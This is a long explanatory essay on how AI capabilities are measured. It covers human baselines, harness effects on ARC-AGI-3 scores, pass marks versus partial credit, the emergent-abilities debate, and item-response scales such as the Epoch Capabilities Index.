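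The foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2, shows how far apart two human baselines can be on the same questions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct task. Every task in the final set was solved by at least two people. But the success rate for individual attempts was only 62, 66 or 75 per cent, depending on which attempts the researchers included and how they combined them. An AI system that scored 70 per cent would be roughly level with the average tester but 30 points behind the panel as a whole.

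When the human baseline is the best person's score, it tends to rise with the number of people tested. If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.5 above, and the best of a hundred is 2.5 above. In 2017, a program called CheXNet outperformed three of the four radiologists in its study at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. That result doesn't establish how many of the world's radiologists are better than CheXNet.

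Recent tests vary widely in their human participants and tasks. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and experienced researchers choose and interpret experiments. *VISTA* (2026) evaluates AI agents on several sets of games and describes the people who produced the human score for each set.

| Test | People | Terms | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | Up to 30 minutes a game | Median number of actions among those who finished a level |
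| GameWorld | 2 computer science students | 100 actions a task | The novice's result, as used in *VISTA* |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | 2 minutes a game | Median score |
| TasteVal | 24 researchers, at least 2 a task | 4 to 16 hours' paid preparation, same time and computing budget | Best attempt |

An agent that beats the human score on GameWorld has beaten one student. On AI GameStore, it has beaten people who had only two minutes with an unfamiliar game, too little time for anyone to get far. TasteVal's standard is the better of two experts, which is much more demanding but still only slightly above a typical expert.

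The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is also harder to match than the word "median" suggests, because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. If eight people out of ten give up on a hard level, the baseline comes from the two who didn't. The score for a level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the baseline number of actions and $a$ is the number the AI took. If a level takes people 10 actions and an AI system 20, the system scores 25 per cent. From the foundation's records of play, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A system could therefore outperform the average tester with half the score that the benchmark treats as human level.

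The tools people are allowed to use also affect what a baseline means. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online workers, paid £15 an hour, answered questions and could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Such a baseline partly measures the AI tools available at the time, and it will rise as they improve. *TasteVal* gave its researchers an AI system to write their code but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results, the skills being tested.

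Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complained that machine-learning researchers had no agreed way of testing people for comparison with AI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capability. Under this standard, developers should describe who the people were, how they were recruited and how their performance was elicited, and report the human results and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison. McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports call a model "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. Their standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it with a weak baseline,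 but readers could at least see the weakness.

### Two scores for one model

Observed performance can differ from underlying competence because of how a task is given. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits this distinction to Firestone, who applied it to comparisons between people and machines. For example, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the model on the same set of games.

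The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. At each turn of a game, the harness sends the model the current state of the board, and the model reasons privately before replying with an action. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model loses this reasoning after each turn and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the private reasoning from one turn to the next and to condense the record when it grows too long.

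The two headline scores also came from runs with different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

Astra's score of 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness is the right figure for comparing it with other models, because that harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent under it. Many reports compared that 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so. The rise under the same harness, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still very large.

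OpenAI had criticised the official harness in July, arguing that it forced the model to work out each game afresh at every turn and left out settings that developers normally use. Turning those settings on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI's objection is reasonable if the question is how AI compares with people, because the human testers, though they had no scratch pad, could remember what they had been planning a moment earlier. For that comparison, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the human conditions.

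The foundation distrusted harnesses because of early tests in which one built by researchers at Duke University raised the model Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. This suggested that the researchers had supplied strategies suited to particular games. The concern applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which manages memory in a general way and raised the score on games that ARC Prize keeps private. But rivals' models may gain just as much from software built around them. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is therefore poor evidence that it is ahead of its competitors.

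OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had effectively reached "human parity", because it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That figure comes from the Provider Adapter runs and ignores cost. Averaged over the set's 55 games, the cheaper of the two headline runs cost about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The surveys in the previous section asked AI researchers when machines would do tasks better and more cheaply than people, and on this test Astra met only the first condition.

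### Where "superhuman" stops being clear

Chess is one of the clearest cases of superhuman performance, because no person can beat the best programs under the normal rules. Other games are less clear. Go programs that are far stronger than any professional in ordinary play have lost to strange tactics that wouldn't fool a person. OpenAI's system for the team video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019, but only with a restricted choice of characters. Whether these programs count as superhuman depends on whether we judge them by their usual play or their worst, and on whether they must play the full game.

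Persuasion varies in even more ways, so a claim of superhuman persuasion means little unless it specifies the audience, the medium and the human competition. In one experiment, language models did better than most human commenters on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds through written arguments. The result doesn't show how the same models would do with a hostile listener, in a negotiation that lasts for months, or compared with a professional campaigner.

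Human grading can also become unreliable when AI is far better than people. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that if researchers in 1970 had scored chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves, this would have worked well for decades. It would have failed in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. A program that played better than its graders would have lost marks for moves they didn't understand.

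In many tests outside games, experts supply the correct answers, so a program that outperforms them can be marked wrong. Manheim's example is a program that detects a cancer on a scan before any doctor could see it. The answer key lists the patient as healthy, so the program's correct answer counts as an error. Somebody could find the mistake by checking whether the patient has a visible cancer a year later, but Manheim doubts that anyone would. The problem is worse for treatment, because doctors would reject a drug that seemed wrong to them, and nobody would learn whether it would have helped.

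Saturation can also hide superhuman ability. In contest mathematics, for example, the best people and the best models may both get everything right. Manheim notes that self-driving cars that obey the speed limit have fewer accidents than human drivers, but this doesn't show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. A system can't score more than 100 per cent on any game in ARC-AGI-3, so one that needs half as many actions as the baseline gets the same total as one that only matches it. ARC Prize could report that Astra had used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average only because it had kept the raw counts.

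### Tests that can register more than human ability

Chess ratings come from the results of games, so programs can earn ratings by playing one another, without anyone having to understand the moves. This is the cleanest remedy, but it works only where a contest has a winner. In other kinds of work, someone has to judge which of two answers is better, and they may not recognise an answer that is better than anything they could produce.

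Open-ended optimisation tasks don't need a judge. Epoch AI points to AlgoTune, which measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. A computer can time the result, and people's best efforts provide a baseline that a system can pass and then keep improving. The same approach suits other tasks where the goal is to raise or lower a measurable quantity, but not writing a legal argument or a novel.

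For written work, Epoch AI suggests judging AI systems the way professions already judge their own members. In 2025, official judges at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. AI systems could similarly compete for a conference's best-paper award, submit articles to law reviews or enter short-story contests. These tests would be closer to real work than a benchmark, but the judging is less reliable than its prestige suggests. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of three years of research papers in which people evaluated long generated texts, found that study designs varied greatly and that the papers often omitted important details of their methods. Judges may also fail to value work that is too far ahead of them, as with the grandmasters' grades. This problem affects mathematical proofs least,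 because judges can check proofs they could not have found themselves.

That makes unsolved mathematical problems attractive as tests, since a correct solution goes beyond what people have done so far. Epoch AI has collected open problems whose solutions a program can check, and it treats each one as a case study because a percentage solved would mean little. The number solved depends heavily on which problems people choose and how hard anyone had tried to solve them before. A problem may also turn out to have been solved already. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that one company's apparent proof was a misrepresented result from a literature search.

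In September 2026, Terence Tao published on his blog an open letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics. According to Huxiu, they accept that AI has recently solved important problems, but object to AI companies using the number of open problems solved as a measure of their models. They also object that companies time these announcements to suit product launches and leave mathematicians to check and explain the proofs. Haste also raises the risk of plagiarism, because software that verifies a proof doesn't show where its ideas came from.

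Tao also worries that good problems are scarce. A good problem is hard but approachable, and people who work on it often develop methods that matter more than the answer. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. The letter objects that testing AI on open problems uses up something valuable, which a benchmark of exam questions does not. It doesn't dispute that solving open problems is evidence of ability.

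A project called First Proof partly gets around this. Eleven mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had already solved, and kept the solutions encrypted. The problems are new to the AI systems, and solving them doesn't take an open question away from anyone. But because people have already solved them, they can show only that AI has matched research mathematicians, not how far it has surpassed them.

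## Choosing between a pass mark and partial credit

The designer of a metric must also decide how to mark each attempt. A pass mark gives full credit or none, while partial credit gives some credit for unfinished or nearly correct work. ARC-AGI-2, the test of coloured-grid puzzles described in the previous section, uses a pass mark. Test-takers get two tries at each puzzle, and a try counts only if every cell of the answer is correct.

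OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.5 scored about 0 per cent on this test. The company's o3 model scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and OpenAI reported 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AI may have made no progress on such puzzles for years and then improved suddenly, or it may have improved steadily, since a pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden.

### Success on a task with many steps

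Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{20}$.

| Accuracy on each step | Full success, 5 steps | Full success, 20 steps | Full success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

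On the 20-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 90 per cent adds 11 points to the full-success rate, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent adds 70. The longer the task, the higher the per-step accuracy at which the full-success rate starts to rise steeply. A model with 95 per cent accuracy per step completes about 77 per cent of 5-step tasks but less than 1 per cent of 100-step ones.

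Small tests make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A model with 80 per cent accuracy per step has a true success rate of 1.2 per cent on 20-step tasks. On a test of 50 such tasks, it is more likely than not to score zero, the same as a model that gets every step wrong.

Real steps are rarely independent. A model that misreads its instructions may get most of the steps wrong, and a model that checks its work can fix an early mistake. Both effects make full success more common than in the table. If errors cluster so strongly that a model gets either every step right or every step wrong, the rate of full success equals the accuracy per step, and the steep part disappears.

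### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether sudden gains in language models came from the models or from how the tests were marked. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and Google's LaMDA models did until about $10^{23}$.

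*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, cites results on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 per cent of answers right, one with 13 billion 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion 80 per cent. If every answer had three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be 22, 43 and 93 per cent. For each doubling in model size, the share of correct answers grew three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, while accuracy per digit grew more slowly than before. This calculation is rough, since digits in a sum depend on one another, but it shows how marking whole answers can make slowing progress look as if it is speeding up.

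Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that requiring an exact match could disguise gradual gains, and they checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. They measured the models' cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct text a higher probability. The loss was already falling among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered exact-match scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

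Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a model they could test. They assumed that loss falls smoothly as a model's number of parameters, $N$, increases. The probability of getting one token right (a token is a word, part of a word or a group of digits) is then

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. If an answer is $L$ tokens long, the chance of an exact match is roughly $p^L$, the same formula as for the 20-step task. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly $L(1-p)$, which changes in proportion to $p$ and has no artificial cliff. The paper acknowledges that tokens are not really independent.

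They then gave four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. The researchers then re-marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

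"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives one mark or none. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway. A more direct test re-marked LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which takes account of the probabilities the model assigned to the answers, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

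Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. But when they counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire an ability to reconstruct images. This shows that a pass mark is enough to produce a jump, though not that it produced every recorded jump. They said explicitly that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

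### Jumps that survive smoother marking

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct answer is 9724 and a model gives 2724, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is out by 7,000. But Schaeffer and colleagues needed only to show that the answers were changing gradually, and edit distance can do that. Berti and colleagues' criticism of the graphs is stronger. The graphs show results for the larger test sets on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10 to nearly 100 per cent looks about as large as a rise from 1 to 10 per cent. They also note that Wei and colleagues had found jumps even with partial credit on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

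Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a better-controlled reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the probability that the model assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until that point.

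The Brier score is harder to interpret because it did improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues used a version that adds up the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random scores 1.5 on average. It can reduce this to 0.75 by spreading its confidence evenly, without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 before the threshold. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA may also have come from spreading confidence more evenly.

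After the threshold, however, scores climbed gradually. This bend in the curve is less abrupt than a sudden leap but just as hard to forecast, because neither the pass mark nor the smoother metrics showed any sign beforehand that scores would improve.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and in random choices such as their starting values. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of models largely succeeded and another largely failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure based on loss. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A developer who trains only one model at each size may therefore see a jump because one model happened to be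 in the failing group and the next in the successful one.

They found a similar split in 80 partly retrained copies of a small language model that took MMLU. The copies in the lower group scored near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Much of the jump in that experiment therefore came from learning the answer format. Repeating such experiments with the largest models would be expensive, so nobody knows how much of those models' progress depends on this kind of luck.

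Studies of many models tend to find smooth curves. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed about 5,750 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Individual models' scores could still jump, because an average over models whose scores jump at different sizes will rise smoothly.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models change abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. Re-marking the answers on a smoother scale is therefore a good test of whether a particular jump came from the marking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also trying different prompts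 and checking easy and hard questions separately, because combining the questions can create an apparent threshold.

### Ways to see below the pass mark

The log-probability of the right answer is the most sensitive of the usual measures, and can show a change from one chance in a million to one in a thousand. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how well it tracks training compute across five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. That fell to about 40 per cent when they used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, and accuracy tracked compute less well still.

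Accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model might raise the probability of the right answer from 2 to 4 per cent while raising that of a wrong answer from 1 to 5 per cent, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. The log-probability of the right answer has improved, but the model now chooses the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues conclude that predicting accuracy also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. The Brier score doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on those probabilities too.

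Log-probability is also a poor measure for some tasks. A program or a legal argument can be right in many ways, so the probability a system assigns to one reference answer is weak evidence of whether it can do the job. Two models that predict text equally well overall may also differ greatly in what they can do, as happened in a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues, cited by Berti and colleagues.

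Measuring a pass rate over repeated attempts doesn't require a single reference answer. If one system solves a coding problem once in 1,000 tries and its successor once in 100, both will probably fail on a single try, even though the pass rate has risen tenfold. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report used pass rates on coding problems to predict GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The method needs problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest.

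Measuring very low pass rates takes many attempts and a reliable way to check the answers. A rare success can also be a lucky guess, especially on multiple-choice questions. A coding assistant that succeeds once in 100 tries is useful only if an easy check, such as an automatic test, can pick out the success. How reliable a system has to be is a separate choice, which also arises when tasks are measured by how long they take people.

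For long tasks, designers can give credit for milestones, such as finding the right file, extracting the figures and sending the finished report. This shows where a system gets stuck, but an average score hides how the failures are distributed, which would matter a lot to an employer. Suppose three systems each complete 90 per cent of the steps in a set of 20-step tasks. The first fails two steps in every task, so it completes no tasks. The second fails steps independently, so it completes about 12 per cent of the tasks. The third has all its failures in one task out of ten, so it completes 90 per cent.

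Two published scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of AI agents that operate a computer, are easy to misread. One model scored 20.6 per cent for full completion, and a different model scored 72.6 per cent with partial credit. Because both the model and the measure differ, you can't tell from the gap how much one model improved or how much unfinished work it produced. A fair comparison would give full-completion and partial-credit scores for each model.

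Milestone credit can also overstate how useful partly completed work is. An agent that books the right flight and the right hotel, but for different weeks, has completed most of the steps and may still leave the traveller worse off than if it had done nothing. If the early steps are easy, a system can earn most of the marks without getting close to the hard part. Developers who train for the milestone score then have a reason to improve the easy steps further. Milestone credit is better for tracking how a system is improving, but full completion is a better guide to whether it is ready to use.

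Another approach is to fit a curve from training compute directly to benchmark scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) claims that a simple law predicts accuracy well. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for the length of the text given to the model, and reports that its fits hold for models not used in the fitting, across a thousandfold range of compute. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies in which benchmark scores were noisy and only weakly related to loss. It therefore estimates the score developers can expect from a given amount of compute, after further training.

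Forecasting with any of these curves requires scores that have started to change. If every model in the data scores zero, a curve that rises next year fits as well as one that never rises. Fitted capability scales, covered in the next section, are meant to avoid this problem by combining tests of different difficulty.

### What the flat line on ARC-AGI-2 justified

In April 2025, a few weeks after the release of ARC-AGI-2, a forum user argued that artificial general intelligence would not be imminent even by 2030. The evidence included a list of seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, each with a score of 0.0 per cent. The user wrote that a chart of these scores would be mostly a flat line, and that nobody could use it to draw a trend of rapid progress towards general intelligence. A commenter objected that several of the listed models didn't appear in the published results, and that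 the current leaderboard gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.8 per cent (one puzzle in a set of 120) and o3-mini 1.5 per cent.

The low scores did show that the models of the time could not solve puzzles that members of the public got right in well over half of their attempts. Good results in written exams had therefore not carried over to this kind of problem. The author was also right that these scores could not support a rising trend line.

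The zeros couldn't show that progress was flat either. If a puzzle takes 20 independent steps, a model that improves from 50 to 75 per cent accuracy per step will still solve only about one puzzle in 300. On a test of 120 puzzles, it would usually score zero both before and after the improvement. The zeros were therefore poor evidence for the author's wider view that progress was slow and that models would probably be only somewhat better in two years.

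Better evidence was available within weeks. The ARC Prize Foundation's older and easier test, ARC-AGI-1, uses the same kind of puzzle. In April 2025, o3 scored 41 per cent on it at a low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at a medium one. It scored no more than 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at either setting. Together, the two tests showed that models were getting better at such puzzles, but not how soon they would solve the harder ones. The foundation had designed ARC-AGI-2 to be hard for existing AI, so low scores at its release were to be expected.

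Flat scores had already led researchers to suspect a barrier that more scale was enough to overcome. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues describe how Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, later scored above chance.

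The commenter who disputed the forum author's figures also suggested that models might jump to very high scores on ARC-AGI-2 within a generation or two, as they had on other benchmarks. This forecast was closer to what happened, but the zero scores were no better evidence for it than for the author's forecast.

The later rise also doesn't prove that earlier models had been improving steadily below the pass mark. Most of the models on the list answered without working through a problem at length, whereas o3 and its successors were trained to reason before answering. The flat line may have accurately shown what the older approach could do. We can't tell from the scores, because they would look the same whether GPT-4 was much closer to solving the puzzles than GPT-2 or no closer at all.

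The improvement from o3 to Astra was large by any reasonable marking scheme. With 20 independent steps per puzzle, a rise from 3 to 95 per cent means the error rate on each step fell more than sixtyfold in 16 months, from 16 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The pass mark could have made the improvement look more sudden than it was, but it could not have produced a change of that size by itself.

Giving a mark for each correct cell, the obvious form of partial credit, would not have provided a useful warning. In many of the puzzles most of the grid stays the same, so a program that simply copied the original grid could earn a high score. Giving each model hundreds of tries at every puzzle and reporting how often it succeeded would have been more informative, as would adding puzzles whose difficulty fell between the two versions of the test.

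## Placing models and tasks on one scale

Puzzles of intermediate difficulty would have revealed more about early models, but they would also have changed every model's score. o3 solved 53 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and at most 3 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would have scored about 28 per cent. With nine ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, it would have scored about 48 per cent. Neither score is more correct, because the amount of ability that a percentage point represents depends on which questions the designers chose.

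A score, like a count of superhuman tasks, rises fastest where many questions are about equally difficult. The choice of questions therefore stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so a chart of scores over time mixes this distortion with real progress. A steeper slope, a sudden jump or a claim that AI is "halfway" to some goal may result from the choice of questions alone.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. If it had 300 problems and a new model raised the best score from 30 to 50 per cent, the model might be much better at mathematics, or the 60 newly solved problems might all have needed one skill that earlier models lacked. Nobody could tell which from the score. A score of 50 per cent also wouldn't mean that AI is halfway to automating mathematics, because nobody chose the problems to be equal steps towards that. It can even be unclear which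 of two models is better. FrontierMath sorts its problems into four tiers of difficulty, and one model might solve 60 per cent of Tiers 1 to 3 and 5 per cent of Tier 4, while another solves 40 per cent of Tiers 1 to 3 and 20 per cent of Tier 4.

The best score on Tier 4, the hardest tier, was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10 per cent in early 2026, but by June GPT-5.5 had reached about 75 per cent and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 per cent. In September, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to OpenAI's results as reproduced by the software company Vellum.

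These scores come from different versions of FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a version that corrected errors in 42 per cent of the whole collection and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections explain little of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would correspond to about 9 per cent on the sound ones.

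It is harder to say when progress was fastest, because the answer depends on the measure. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points, and Astra beat Fable 5 by only 10. But Fable 5 left about half as many problems unsolved as GPT-5.5, while Astra left only a fifth as many as Fable 5.

### How an item response model works

Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit papers of different difficulty. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. An item response model estimates both together, on one scale. Its simplest version for AI benchmarks is

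$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The curve is S-shaped, so the same gain in capability adds a different number of points depending on where the model starts. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability has these effects:

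| Capability minus difficulty at the start | Score before | Score after | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1 |

Solving the equation for capability converts a model's score into an estimate of its capability. On FrontierMath Tier 4, again with a slope of 1, the gain from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 is about 0.9 units and the gain from Fable 5 to Astra is about 1.7. The second figure is unreliable because Astra missed only one problem. If it had missed two, its gain would have been about 1.0, and if it had missed none, the equation would have given it infinite capability. A single benchmark can't reliably place a model that scores near the top or bottom of its range.

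The slope shows how widely a benchmark's tasks spread in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that its index rates as equally difficult. To raise its expected score from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 35 more points on the index for WeirdML, but only about 13 more for ARC-AGI. If capability grew steadily, scores would rise much faster on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

To compare models that never took the same test, the method relies on other models that link the tests. Suppose every slope is 1. An old model scores 50 per cent on test A. A middle model scores 88 per cent on test A and 27 per cent on a harder test B, and a new model scores 73 per cent on test B. The scores on test A put the middle model 2 units above the old one. The scores on test B put that test 1 unit above the middle model and the new model 1 unit above the test, so the new model is 4 units above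 the old one. The equation also predicts that the new model would score 98 per cent on test A and the old model 5 per cent on test B. Anyone with access to both models could check these predictions.

Two sets of benchmarks can't be placed on one scale if too few results link them. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results link these to the public benchmarks for readers to compare Anthropic's numbers with Epoch AI's.

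The scores alone don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Researchers must therefore fix two values by convention, as the Celsius scale once did by setting the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100. They can then compare gaps between models, but they can't say that a model with a capability of 160 is twice as capable as one with 80, because zero is arbitrary.

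### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a program adjust these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. For their two conventions, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit did not use release dates or training compute.

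On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The order matches what most users would expect, which is weak evidence that the scale is sound. The fitted values explained on average 71 per cent of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent for those with more than 40. The equation was fitted to these same scores, so the percentages don't show how well it would predict new ones.

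Ho and colleagues' check against outside data is more informative. It compared models' estimated capability with their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models that had both figures, and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. Six benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but each had results for at most 13 of the models.

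Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* says that the index uses 41 benchmarks and that Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it rates, funded the original paper. The index itself belongs to Epoch AI alone. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current method also calculates how uncertain each capability estimate is, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, where benchmarks are most informative.

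| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by convention |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by convention |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
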